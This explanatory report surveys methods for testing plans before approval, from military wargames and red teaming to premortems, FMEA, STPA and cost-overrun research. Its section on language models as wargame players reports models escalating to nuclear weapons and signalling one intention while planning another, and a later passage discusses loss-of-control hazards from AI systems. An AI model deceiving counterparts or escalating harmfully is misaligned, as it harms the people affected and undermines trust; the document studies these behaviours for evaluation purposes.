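If the shop adds a $5 delivery charge, a rival can start advertising free delivery. A survey of customers would not reveal this, because the rival decides only after seeing the charge. Military planners nearly always face an opponent who responds, so before a commander approves a plan, the staff plays it out against people acting as the enemy.

### Action, reaction and counteraction

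US military doctrine calls a candidate plan a course of action. Under Joint Publication 5-0, the planning manual reissued in July 2025, a staff develops several courses of action, wargames each one, compares them and recommends one to the commander. The Air Command and Staff College's *Joint Campaigning JC5520 Syllabus* (2026) lists five qualities the wargame should help confirm. A plan should achieve the mission (suitability), be possible with the forces and time available (feasibility), be worth the losses and resources it involves (acceptability), differ from the alternatives (distinguishability), and cover who does what, when, where and how (completeness).

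The staff first lists its forces, its assumptions and the critical events, such as a river crossing. For each event, the friendly side acts, the players representing the enemy react, and the friendly side makes a counteraction. An umpire rules on the results and a recorder writes them down. If there is time, the staff plays each plan against both the enemy's most likely response and its most dangerous one. For the delivery charge, one round might look like this:

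| Turn | Move | What the recorder notes |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The shop adds a $5 charge | About 10% of orders lost |
| Reaction | The rival offers free delivery for a month | The loss could double |
| Counteraction | The shop drops the charge on orders over $50 | The owner must decide within days, and the website can't yet do this |

The last note is the most useful because the owner learns from it about a decision that may come up and work to finish beforehand.

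The staff settles the criteria for comparing plans before the game begins. Suppose plan A scores 3 for income and 1 for keeping customers, while plan B scores 1 and 3. A wins 7 to 5 if income counts double, but B wins by the same score if keeping customers counts double. A staff that chose the weights after the game could make either plan win.

### What a red team does

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) distinguishes a red team from a red cell. A red cell plays an adversary or another important party, so it would work out how the rival shop might respond to the charge. A red team challenges the plan itself, including its evidence and logic.

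One red-teaming technique is an assumptions review. The team marks every assumption in the plan, including unstated ones, which are often signaled by words like "typically" and "generally". For each assumption, it asks what evidence supports it and what would happen to the plan if the assumption were wrong. Suppose the migration plan includes the statement that other programs "generally" reach the orders through the main application. A reviewer who asks which programs don't may discover that billing reads the table directly.

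In argument mapping, the team writes each assumption, fact, inference and conclusion on a separate slip of paper and lays the slips out, working backwards from the final recommendation. This makes gaps in the reasoning easier to see.

Stakeholder mapping is the technique best suited to finding side effects. The team lists everyone who could affect the plan or be affected by it. For the delivery charge, that list should include housebound customers. Following the handbook, the team then narrows the list to those with the most power to help or hinder the plan. This step would probably remove housebound customers, so an approver concerned about side effects should keep the full list.

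The handbook recommends a red team of about six, mixing specialists with clear thinkers from outside the field. A red cell should work apart from the planners, so that it doesn't know their intentions, and should include experts on the adversary. Without such experts, its members may assume that the adversary thinks as they do. Before Pearl Harbor, American officials knew that Japan's leaders considered an attack on the United States risky, and wrongly concluded that Japan would not attack.

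Modern Civil Service's *Skills wargaming and red teaming* (2023) describes an office that gives Britain's defence secretary independent advice and uses wargames and red teaming to test strategies before the Ministry of Defence implements them.

A red team also needs a sponsor who sets its question, gives it authority and is willing to act on its findings. Without a willing sponsor, a review can do harm. The handbook warns that a token challenge may increase confidence in a bad plan because the plan appears to have passed a test.

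### The games before Midway

In May 1942, Japanese commanders met on the battleship Yamato to rehearse their attack on Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, chief of staff to the fleet's commander, ran the wargame and was its chief umpire.

In the game as reported in the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021), the player commanding the American forces sent bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers. An umpire rolled dice and scored nine hits, enough to sink Akagi and Kaga. Ugaki reduced the nine hits to three, which saved Akagi. Kaga was still sunk, but it reappeared in a later game about the next campaign. In the real battle in June, American aircraft sank both ships and the two other Japanese carriers there.

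The story depends on one witness, Mitsuo Fuchida, who commanded Akagi's air group. Historians have shown that he was wrong about other events, including how close the Japanese carriers were to launching their own attack when the Americans struck. Ugaki's ruling may also have been sound, because heavy bombers from Midway attacked the carriers in the real battle and hit nothing, while dive bombers from American carriers did the damage.

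The historians Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully nevertheless dismiss the whole game as "four days of scripted silliness". But earlier Japanese wargames had led planners to change parts of the attack on Pearl Harbor, according to CIMSEC, a maritime security organisation.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Sixty years later, the US Joint Forces Command held Millennium Challenge, an exercise that cost about $250 million and combined live forces with computer simulation. It tested new ways of fighting that the command itself was developing. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the opposing side, which represented a hostile state in the Persian Gulf.

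Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle courier, so the American side could not intercept them electronically. When its fleet approached, he struck first with a mass of cruise missiles and small boats. The simulation recorded the loss of 16 ships, including an aircraft carrier.

The controllers refloated the fleet and resumed the exercise. Van Riper later complained that they had ordered him to reveal some of his air defences and forbidden him to shoot down aircraft bringing in American troops. He stepped down as commander partway through the exercise. The command's own report, published years later, acknowledged that controllers had restricted the opposing side until "the end state was scripted".

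Refloating the ships was defensible, since thousands of people still needed to train. Officials also argued that the exercise had placed the fleet unrealistically close to shore. But controllers can restart a game and still report how the first attempt ended. The later restrictions are harder to defend, because they ruled out the moves most likely to expose faults in the new ideas.

In both cases, people with an interest in the plan had power over the rules. Ugaki served the admiral whose operation he was judging, and Joint Forces Command was testing its own concepts. In *Adjudication*, Downes-Martin (2013) argues that umpires are dominant players, though designers treat them as impartial. He considers their rulings least reliable for new problems where they have little experience or data to draw on.

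The same thing could happen in the shop. If the manager who proposed the delivery charge also decides how many customers leave in the game, the result will mostly be the manager's own guess. The owner could appoint a different umpire, have someone record every overruled result, and ask for those results before approving the charge.

### Testing competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer developed analysis of competing hypotheses, a method for intelligence work, at the CIA. An analyst lists several explanations of a situation, only one of which can be true, and marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. The explanation with the least evidence against it ranks first. This discourages analysts from collecting evidence that fits their favourite explanation but fits the others equally well.

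Suppose a country moves tanks to its neighbour's border:

| Evidence | Exercise | Bluff | Invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks are near the border | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| They moved secretly, at night | consistent | inconsistent | consistent |
| Blood supplies have arrived | inconsistent | inconsistent | consistent |
| No reservists have been called up | consistent | consistent | inconsistent |

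The tanks don't help to choose between the explanations. Two pieces of evidence count against a bluff. Exercise and invasion tie for first place, with one piece against each.

The explanations tie despite a large difference in the strength of the evidence. Suppose blood supplies would arrive before 60% of invasions but only 2% of exercises, which favours invasion by 30 to 1. Suppose also that reservists would stay at home in 90% of exercises and 30% of invasions, which favours exercise by 3 to 1. If these clues are independent, together they favour invasion by 10 to 1. But if exercises are 20 times as common as invasions, an exercise is still twice as likely. The handbook's version allows a double mark for especially strong evidence but has no step for considering how common each explanation is.

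Controlled tests of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses have found little benefit. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave 50 intelligence analysts statistics about four fictional tribes and asked how likely a person was to belong to each. Half had just learned the method and used it for the task. They were better than the other analysts at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate.

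A statistical correction worked much better. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. The task suited statistics better than most intelligence work does, since the analysts had all the relevant numbers. An earlier experiment by Lehner and colleagues (2008) used a more realistic problem, the investigation of an explosion on a US battleship. The method reduced confirmation bias, but only among participants without experience in intelligence analysis.

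### Assigned and sincere dissenters

A devil's advocate argues that a plan will fail, whatever their own opinion. In a 1990 review of experiments, Charles Schwenk found that using a devil's advocate led to better decisions than relying on a single expert's recommendation.

Sincere disagreement seems to work better still. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that groups with a dissenter who believed the minority view came up with more and better solutions than groups with any of three versions of an assigned devil's advocate. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found that groups whose members really disagreed were less inclined to look only for information supporting their first choice, and that assigning a devil's advocate helped less.

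One likely reason is that people can dismiss an objection more easily when they know someone was assigned to make it. A manager can't order an employee to disagree sincerely, but can find someone who already has doubts and add them to the review. A language model told to attack a plan is also an assigned advocate, so approvers might discount its objections too, although these experiments didn't test that.

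### Why a wargame gives no probabilities

A wargame can show that a plan might fail in a particular way, but not how often it would. A handful of games, like a handful of simulator runs, can easily miss a rare disaster. If the staff's only game ended in disaster, the statistics alone would be consistent with a true disaster rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%.

Playing more games reduces this uncertainty but doesn't correct mistakes in the rules or unrealistic players. Players also learn from one game to the next, so the results are not independent.

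One game can still be enough to reveal a weakness. Ugaki couldn't judge from the dice rolled on the Yamato how likely he was to lose two carriers, but he could have asked his commanders what the fleet would do if that happened, even while rejecting the score.

### Language models as players

Language models make it easy to run many wargames. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models each run simulations of eight fictional nations over 14 turns. The nations chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, even when the scenario began without a conflict. Nuclear attacks were rare, and most came from a version of GPT-4 without safety training.

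*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) compared older models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts often made similar choices overall but differed on particular actions. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change its choices. That is a serious flaw in a red cell, which has to respond as a particular adversary would.

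Newer models have not become reliably cautious. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model chose to give in, even when losing. The models also reasoned about their opponents' intentions and sometimes signalled one thing while planning another.

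The 95% figure describes these models under Payne's rules, which affected the results. GPT-5.2, for example, was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. Running more games would measure the models' behavior more precisely, but it wouldn't show how often real governments would do the same. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025), researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies asked seven models multiple-choice questions about 400 scenarios, and some models recommended escalation much more often than others. Someone using a model to play the enemy should therefore try several models and treat each new move as a possibility to investigate.

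### Machine-written courses of action

The US Air Force has compared plans written by people and by software in a series of experiments called DASH. In the second, planners had to match a given set of aircraft and weapons to a set of targets. Indian Defense News' *U.S. Air Force Reveals AI Outperformed Human Planners in Advanced Battle Management* (2026) describes the third, held in autumn 2025 with planners from the United States, Canada and Britain and tools from six developers. The tasks included planning airstrikes and defending a disabled ship.

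| | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, speed | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3, speed | about 19 minutes | under 1 minute |
| DASH 3, viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% for the best |

The DASH 2 speed figures come from a general quoted by Breaking Defense (2025), which also reported that some of the machine plans would not have worked. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was as accurate as people, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the software's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

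The DASH 3 results, from the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, are more impressive, but they compare the best machine solutions with human plans in general. The officer in charge said his team saw no hallucinations. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted this with the subtle errors that planning algorithms made in other recent Air Force tests. Even a viable plan can be poor or fail once the enemy responds, which a course-of-action wargame is meant to reveal.

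People can't wargame plans as fast as software can generate them. In DASH 2, two companies' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, about 90 of each 300 would be unworkable, and a staff might have time to play out only three or four of the rest.

Automating the umpire would remove this bottleneck. By autumn 2025, the US Army's staff college had built a system that automates rulings human umpires used to make, according to Small Wars Journal. The system gives an AI agent the scenario, joint doctrine, information about the enemy and tables of missile probabilities. Defense.info's *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* (2026) reports that AI increased the amount of work done in a wargame at the college in November 2025.

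With an automated umpire, whoever writes the tables has much of the power that Ugaki had when he overruled a dice roll. If a table overstates how often the fleet's defences stop a missile, every game will favour the fleet. An approver can check for this by having someone outside the planning team change the doubtful numbers and rerun the games.

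## Premortems, failure mode analysis and systems-theoretic hazard analysis

A wargame would probably not expose the lost rule, because nobody is attacking the shop's migration. Engineers have other ways to find how a plan could fail without an opponent, including the premortem, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA).

### Imagining that the plan has failed

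The psychologist Gary Klein designed the premortem for project teams and describes it in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). After a briefing on the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially those they would normally be too polite to mention. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, until all the reasons are recorded. Afterwards the project manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

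In one session, a man who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that an algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. At the shop, a billing programmer might write "someone deleted a customer who still had orders", but only if the engineers had invited a billing programmer to the session.

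Klein writes that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. The 1989 paper he cites, by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, doesn't support that wording, because its experiments didn't test whether the reasons were correct. The researchers asked people to explain hypothetical events and examined the number and kind of reasons they gave. People gave more reasons when told to treat the event as certain, but placing it in the past or the future made little difference.

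*The premortem* describes a 2010 experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, in which 178 students reviewed a plan for dealing with H1N1 flu in one of five ways. Premortems lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as other kinds of review did. That helps a team that is too confident. But if a migration has a 90% chance of going well and the engineers already believe this, a premortem that lowers their estimate to 70% makes their forecast worse. A better test would compare how plans turn out with and without a premortem.

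*SIMMER* (2026) tested a similar instruction on language models, telling them to check for possible failures before writing a plan. This reduced GPT-5.4's failures by an average of 1.48 per plan across 100 tasks. Irreversible failures fell by 0.18 per plan, from 0.55, but the margin of error runs from almost no improvement to a reduction of nearly two-thirds.

The wording of such prompts affects which problems a review reports. *PreFlect* (2026) has an agent review its own plan before acting, but tells it to flag at most two errors, and only those that would make the task fail. The migration completes its task, so a review with these instructions could approve it without mentioning the lost rule.

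A model may also be poor at predicting what its own judgment will depend on. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) used several prompts, including a premortem, to ask models in advance which factual questions their forecasts would disagree on. They then generated many separate forecasts of the same event and compared them in pairs to find the actual disagreements. For a basketball game, a model predicted that free throws would matter, but its forecasts differed on how many turnovers one team had forced in an earlier game.

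The predicted questions matched the real ones less often than they would have if the researchers had shuffled the two lists at random. This may be partly because the predictions were broader than the disagreements. The study also doesn't show which questions decided the real events. Still, the result is a reason to ask for several independent forecasts of a plan and compare them, much as Klein has people write their reasons separately.

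### Scoring each failure

Engineers in aerospace and car manufacturing have long used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), and hospitals adopted it in the 1990s. A team maps a process, lists the ways each step could fail, and gives each failure three scores, usually from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be, occurrence is how often the failure is likely to happen, and detection is how hard it would be to notice. The team multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number, then deals with the highest-scoring failures first.

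For the migration, two of the rows might look like this:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The copy leaves out some orders | 9 | 3 | 2 | 54 |
| The lock lasts longer than planned | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |

The longer lock ranks higher, although losing orders is far worse. Missing orders get a low detection score because counting the rows would reveal them. But if the team puts off dealing with this failure because its product is low, nobody may count the rows.

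Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) explain in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* why multiplying the scores is invalid. The scores give only an order, so an 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. In their hospital study, an occurrence score of 8 meant that a failure happened about once a month, and a 9 meant every three or four days. Moving from 8 to 9 therefore makes a failure about eight times as frequent but raises the product by only an eighth.

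Some teams also set a cut-off for the product. In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, two physicists scored each failure separately. The team then agreed on a single score and looked further only at failures with a product of at least 100. With that cut-off, the shop would set aside both failures in the table. The physicists did not formally record how their scores differed, although a large disagreement would itself suggest that a failure needs a closer look.

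### Two teams, one process

Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, summarises the comparison:

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures listed | about 50 | about 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Total of the risk priority numbers | 1,165 | 4,518 | – |

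The teams also disagreed about the five most important failures. They came from different hospitals, so their routines may have differed slightly, but hardly enough to explain a nearly fourfold difference in total risk.

Shebl and colleagues then compared the lists with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a kind the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported problem, which neither team had thought of. The teams also expected most failures to happen at least monthly, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. This difference is weaker evidence against the teams than the missed doses are, because hospital staff don't report every incident.

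An approver could reduce such omissions by giving the team the incident log before it starts. For example, the shop's engineers could read the reports on their last 20 migrations. This wouldn't help them anticipate a kind of failure that had never happened there.

The method also takes a lot of staff time. Westgard quotes an estimate by the same researchers that a typical hospital analysis takes eight people eight 90-minute meetings, or 96 hours in total. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, hospital staff proposed 19 analyses over six months, completed eight, and dropped seven for lack of time.

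### Harm when every part works

FMEA could miss the lost rule even with perfect scores, because the script carries out every step exactly as written and no step fails.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) collects real accidents of this kind. In Washington state, a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When the cars travelled by ferry, the motion triggered the devices, and the cars couldn't be driven off. The devices and the ferries had all worked as designed, but the ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks arrived.

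Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STPA to find such interactions before they cause harm. The analysis begins with losses, meaning anything the people involved would find unacceptable. For the shop, these could be lost orders, lost sales and unsent bills. Analysts then identify hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst circumstances, such as an order having no customer. They don't list possible causes at this stage, such as a bug in the script, because naming some causes this early can make them overlook others.

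The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what sends commands to what, and what feedback they get. The approver controls the AI agent, the agent's script controls the database, and clerks also send commands to the database. Drawing the diagram can reveal a problem immediately. For example, the agent receives a message that the old table is gone, but no feedback about which rules are still in force.

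For each command, the analysts consider four ways it could be unsafe. Here they are for the script's command to lock the orders table:

| Kind of unsafe command | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The script copies the orders without a lock while customers are buying | Orders are missing |
| Given | The script locks the table at the busiest hour | Customers can't order |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The script locks the table after copying has begun | Orders are missing |
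| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The script releases the lock before the new table has the rule | An order has no customer |

The last row describes the migration's flaw. The analysts can turn it into a requirement that the script must not release the lock until the new table enforces the rule. An approver can check this by reading the script or running it on a copy of the database.

Finally, the analysts work out causal scenarios that explain how each hazard could arise. The agent may wrongly assume that copying a table also copies its rules. Leveson and Thomas call this a flaw in the process model, which is the controller's beliefs about the system it controls. A correct command can also fail to take effect. For example, an old faulty record might cause the database to reject the command that adds the rule, and the script might continue anyway.

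STPA can therefore find harm caused by parts that all work as specified, because analysts ask when a normal command would be dangerous instead of how a part could break. If they don't know that billing depends on the rule, though, they may miss that hazard.

### How strong the evidence for STPA is

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, including FMEA, STPA found all the causes the others found and many more, at much lower cost. They cite only presentations at MIT workshops on the method to support this. Some of the extra scenarios may also be impossible or trivial, so a longer list isn't necessarily better.

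A fairer test gives analysts a system that has had an accident, without telling them about the accident. Leveson and Thomas say that in some such tests, only STPA found the cause. Nobody can calculate a success rate from this without knowing how many such tests there were and how often STPA missed the cause.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on an STPA of service reliability. They found defects and judged that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This result is encouraging for such a small effort, but the judgment was made in hindsight, and no other team spent the same time on another method for comparison.

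Researchers have begun applying STPA to AI systems because an AI system can behave exactly as trained and still create a hazard, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out. The paper singles out commands with the wrong timing or duration, since people and AI systems can work at very different speeds. If an agent deletes a table two seconds after starting, an approver who presses "stop" after a minute has given the right command too late to prevent the deletion.

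*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives a requirement that the system detect when a model has become more capable than its safeguards were designed for, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can handle. For the shop, this would mean reviewing its approval procedure whenever it adopts a stronger planner.

### Language models as hazard analysts

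STPA can list 80 unsafe control actions, one of each of four kinds per command, and 320 causal scenarios for a system with only 20 commands, according to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had GPT-4o write such lists for an example from the STPA handbook. About 78% of the unsafe control actions it listed were correct and useful, 12% were correct but useless and 10% were wrong. In two earlier studies of older models, about half or fewer of the outputs were correct.

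The handbook was already public, so GPT-4o may have seen the example in training. The 78% also doesn't measure recall.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that stops a model from skipping any of the four kinds of unsafe control action. For every command, it creates four blank entries, and the model must fill in each one or explain why it doesn't apply. Five models used it to analyse an emergency braking system, a drug infusion pump and an automatic landing system for drones. The number of unsafe control actions they listed still varied widely, from an average of 45 per system for GPT-4o to 183 for Claude Sonnet 4.

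The program can't prevent this variation because the model lists the controllers and commands before the program creates the blanks. If the model leaves the clerks out of the shop's control structure, the analysis will omit a clerk's deletion even though every blank is filled in. Repeating the analysis with the same model may not reveal the gap. When Tetteh and colleagues reran four of the models with different random seeds, the number of unsafe control actions usually varied by no more than 12%.

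Judging how serious a hazard is seems harder for models than describing it. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on cases from the car industry in which a vehicle accelerates or applies power when it shouldn't. Engineers rate how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and whether people could avoid the harm, then look up the combination in a table to get a risk class, rather than multiplying the ratings as in FMEA.

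The models were good at naming who was at risk but often left out details such as a slope or a slippery road. The best F1 score for risk class, averaged over the classes, was 0.261. A few hand-written rules scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. By contrast, two engineers reviewing the cases agreed about 90% of the time before a senior colleague settled their differences.

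When the models didn't write out their reasoning, they rated 14.9% of the cases that needed special safety measures as needing none. Asking them to write it out raised this to 41.0%, so their recall for these cases fell from about 85% to 59%. One Qwen model's overall accuracy still rose from 24% to 53%, probably because low-risk cases are common in the data. An approver choosing a model should therefore look at its recall for serious hazards before its accuracy.

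### How long the list should be

Leveson and Thomas call their four kinds of unsafe control action "provably complete", because every unsafe command belongs to one of them. But each kind can occur in any number of circumstances, and the proof doesn't show that the analysts have thought of every circumstance. Premortems and failure mode analysis have no such proof, even for their categories.

The overlap between two independent lists gives a rough idea of how much is missing. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. In the hospital study, the second team listed 17 of the first team's 50 failures, or 34%. If it also found 34% of all the failures there were to find, the total would be

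50 / 0.34 ≈ 147

Together the teams listed about 83 different failures, so roughly 64 would be missing from both lists. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to notice the obvious failures, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Two language models that overlook the same kinds of failures could produce nearly identical lists, and the estimate of missing failures would then be close to zero.

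Another approach is to keep asking until no new answers appear. When Reber and colleagues compared more forecasts of the same basketball game, the typical number of distinct disagreements rose from 4 with two forecasts to 28 with nine, with no sign of levelling off. For questions about world events, the number levelled off at about five. A list that stops growing shows that this forecaster has nothing more to add, but someone with different knowledge, such as a billing programmer, might.

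*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines eight weeks of incidents in a working system of AI agents. The system's thousands of tests and hundreds of other checks prevented none of the new kinds of incident, but they stopped 87% of incidents from happening again. The longest-lasting failures arose between simple parts that each worked correctly, as in the migration. After the first billing crash, developers could easily add a check that compares the rules on the old and new tables, which would protect every later migration from the same mistake.

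## The record of advance appraisal for projects, regulations and policies

Governments have long forecast the results of roads, dams and pollution rules before approving them, and researchers have compared some of those forecasts with the outcomes. The comparisons are much more thorough for costs than for side effects.

### Cost overruns and missing passengers

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, has built the biggest collection of such comparisons, with more than 16,000 projects from 136 countries. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a review of his 2023 book with the journalist Dan Gardner, reports that 91.5% of these projects went over budget, finished late or both, and that the average cost overrun was 62%. Fewer than 1% finished as planned and also delivered the promised benefits.

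*The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024) breaks the cost overruns down by type, after removing inflation. These are some of its 25 types:

| Type | Projects | Average overrun | On or under budget | More than 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic Games | 23 | 159% | 0% | 78% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 3% | 55% |
| IT | 5,403 | 73% | 59% | 18% |
| Dams | 334 | 71% | 26% | 35% |
| Rail | 540 | 34% | 29% | 25% |
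| Roads | 2,250 | 16% | 42% | 9% |
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 61% | 0% |

Across all 25 types, about 48% of the projects kept to their budgets, so delays must account for much of the 91.5%.

IT projects are the closest to a database migration, and most of them met their budgets. According to strategy+business, the 18% that went more than 50% over budget had an average overrun of 447%. Those projects alone contribute about 80 percentage points to the overall average of 73%, so the others must have averaged roughly 9% under budget. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) likewise found that the most common result was close to the estimate. But an approver can't assume that a small plan will have a small overrun, because the largest overrun in that paper's sample was on a workflow customisation that had a budget of $1,500 and ended up costing $425,000.

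In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) compared actual costs and benefits with forecasts for eight types of public project. On average, construction cost 43% more than forecast and first-year benefits were 17% lower. With these errors, a project forecast to return $2.00 of benefits for each dollar of cost would return $1.16. The averages give each project type equal weight, so six bus projects count as much as all the road projects. The bus projects cost 41% more than forecast, and their benefits were 58% lower.

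Benefit forecasts are much worse for railways than for roads. *Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg, 2009) reports that rail lines carried 51% fewer passengers than forecast on average, and that nine in ten rail forecasts were too high. Road traffic was 9.5% higher than forecast on average. Half of the road forecasts were wrong by more than 20%, but they were too low about as often as too high.

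The owner of the Channel Tunnel between Britain and France told investors that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. Construction went 80% over budget, and revenue was half the forecast. A later evaluation concluded that the British economy would have been better off without the tunnel.

### Optimism, misstatement and selection

Flyvbjerg rejects honest technical error as the main cause of inaccurate forecasts. If it were, overestimates and underestimates should roughly cancel out, as they do for road traffic, and forecasts should improve as methods do. His cost data cover 70 years and show no improvement in accuracy.

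Optimism fits the pattern better. Planners picture the project going well and give too little thought to what could go wrong. But most experiments on this bias used simple tasks and people without professional experience, and Flyvbjerg doubts that experienced forecasters would keep making the same innocent mistake. He puts more weight on strategic misstatement, in which promoters understate costs and exaggerate benefits to win funding. Robert Moses, who ran New York's public works for decades, reportedly did this routinely, then raised the estimate several-fold once construction had begun and asked legislators for the rest.

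Selection can also make approved projects disappointing, through the optimizer's curse. This weakens Flyvbjerg's argument against technical error as an explanation, since even honest errors would not cancel out among the projects that governments chose. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) describes the same effect within a single project. Designers choose each component partly because its estimated cost is low, so the finished design contains too many underestimates.

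The right remedy for an overly favorable forecast depends on its cause. An approver can use results from similar projects to correct for optimism, but needs an independent evaluator or a penalty if the promoter is lying. Choosing the project with the best forecast also tends to pick one whose forecast is too favorable, so the approver needs to mark down the winning forecast even when nobody has done anything wrong.

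### Bad forecasts and bad projects

Flyvbjerg and Bester infer that such large errors probably lead governments to fund projects that lose money overall. Välilä (2024) replies in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database* that the published data measure how far projects missed their forecasts but not how valuable the projects were.

The same percentage errors in forecasts can make one project lose money while another still comes out ahead. Suppose two projects are each forecast to cost $100 million, and both end up costing $143 million. One is forecast to bring benefits of $10 million a year and the other $20 million, and both deliver 17% less than that for 25 years. If a dollar next year is worth 4% less than a dollar today, the first project's benefits are worth about $130 million, which is less than it cost, and the second's are worth about $259 million.

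Välilä ran 1,000 simulations with these average errors, and 87.5% of the projects still produced a net gain. That figure depends heavily on his assumptions. He drew each project's promised yearly benefits evenly from a range of 10% to 50% of its construction cost, and a project at the top of that range would pay for itself in two years if it went as promised. He accepts that large, long-lived projects may well fall below 10%, where errors of this size would usually mean a loss. The simulation also leaves out running costs and harm to third parties. It shows that a project can produce a net gain despite a very bad forecast, but not how often real projects do so.

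In *Project delivery performance*, Chapman (2024) disputes Flyvbjerg's "iron law of megaprojects", which holds that such projects run over budget and late "over and over again". Chapman examined all 138 major road schemes that England completed between 2001 and 2016. The median scheme cost 2.4% more than forecast, and savings on some schemes outweighed overruns on the others. Of the 131 schemes with benefit estimates, 93% had benefits at least equal to their costs.

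The two sides disagree partly about how to summarise similar facts. In Chapman's data, 42% of schemes finished on or under budget, the same share as for roads in Flyvbjerg's database. Flyvbjerg usually reports the mean, which a few very large overruns can raise, while Chapman prefers the median. In a study of 620 Norwegian roads that Chapman cites, the mean overrun was 7.9% and the median 2.0%. But the English schemes also did well in total, which the choice of average can't explain.

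Chapman's benefit figures are less certain than his cost figures. The road agency produced them one or five years after each scheme opened, so they include new forecasts for the rest of the scheme's life. However, anyone can check his data, while Flyvbjerg's database is closed. Both men have a stake in the argument, since Flyvbjerg owns a consulting company and Chapman is a vice president of the Association for Project Management.

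Researchers at Boston University separately found that energy projects cost 40% more to build than expected and finished almost two years late on average. Overruns therefore appear in more than one database, though their size varies greatly with project type and perhaps with who runs the project.

### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting predicts a project's result from the results of similar finished projects. The forecaster sorts the past overruns from smallest to largest, then finds the increase in the estimate that would have covered the desired share of them.

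Suppose the shop's last ten migrations missed their time estimates by −10%, 0%, 0%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 60%, 150% and 400%. An engineer expects the next one to take ten hours. Five of the ten took at most 10% longer than estimated, so 11 hours has about an even chance of being enough. Eight took at most 60% longer, so allowing 16 hours leaves roughly a 20% risk of overrunning.

The Oxford study found that half of the Olympic Games went more than 118% over their original estimates, and a fifth went more than 273% over. A city with a $5 billion bid would therefore need $10.9 billion for an even chance of staying within budget, and nearly $18.7 billion to cut the risk of an overrun to 20%. Olympic budgets typically include an extra 10% to 15% to cover overruns.

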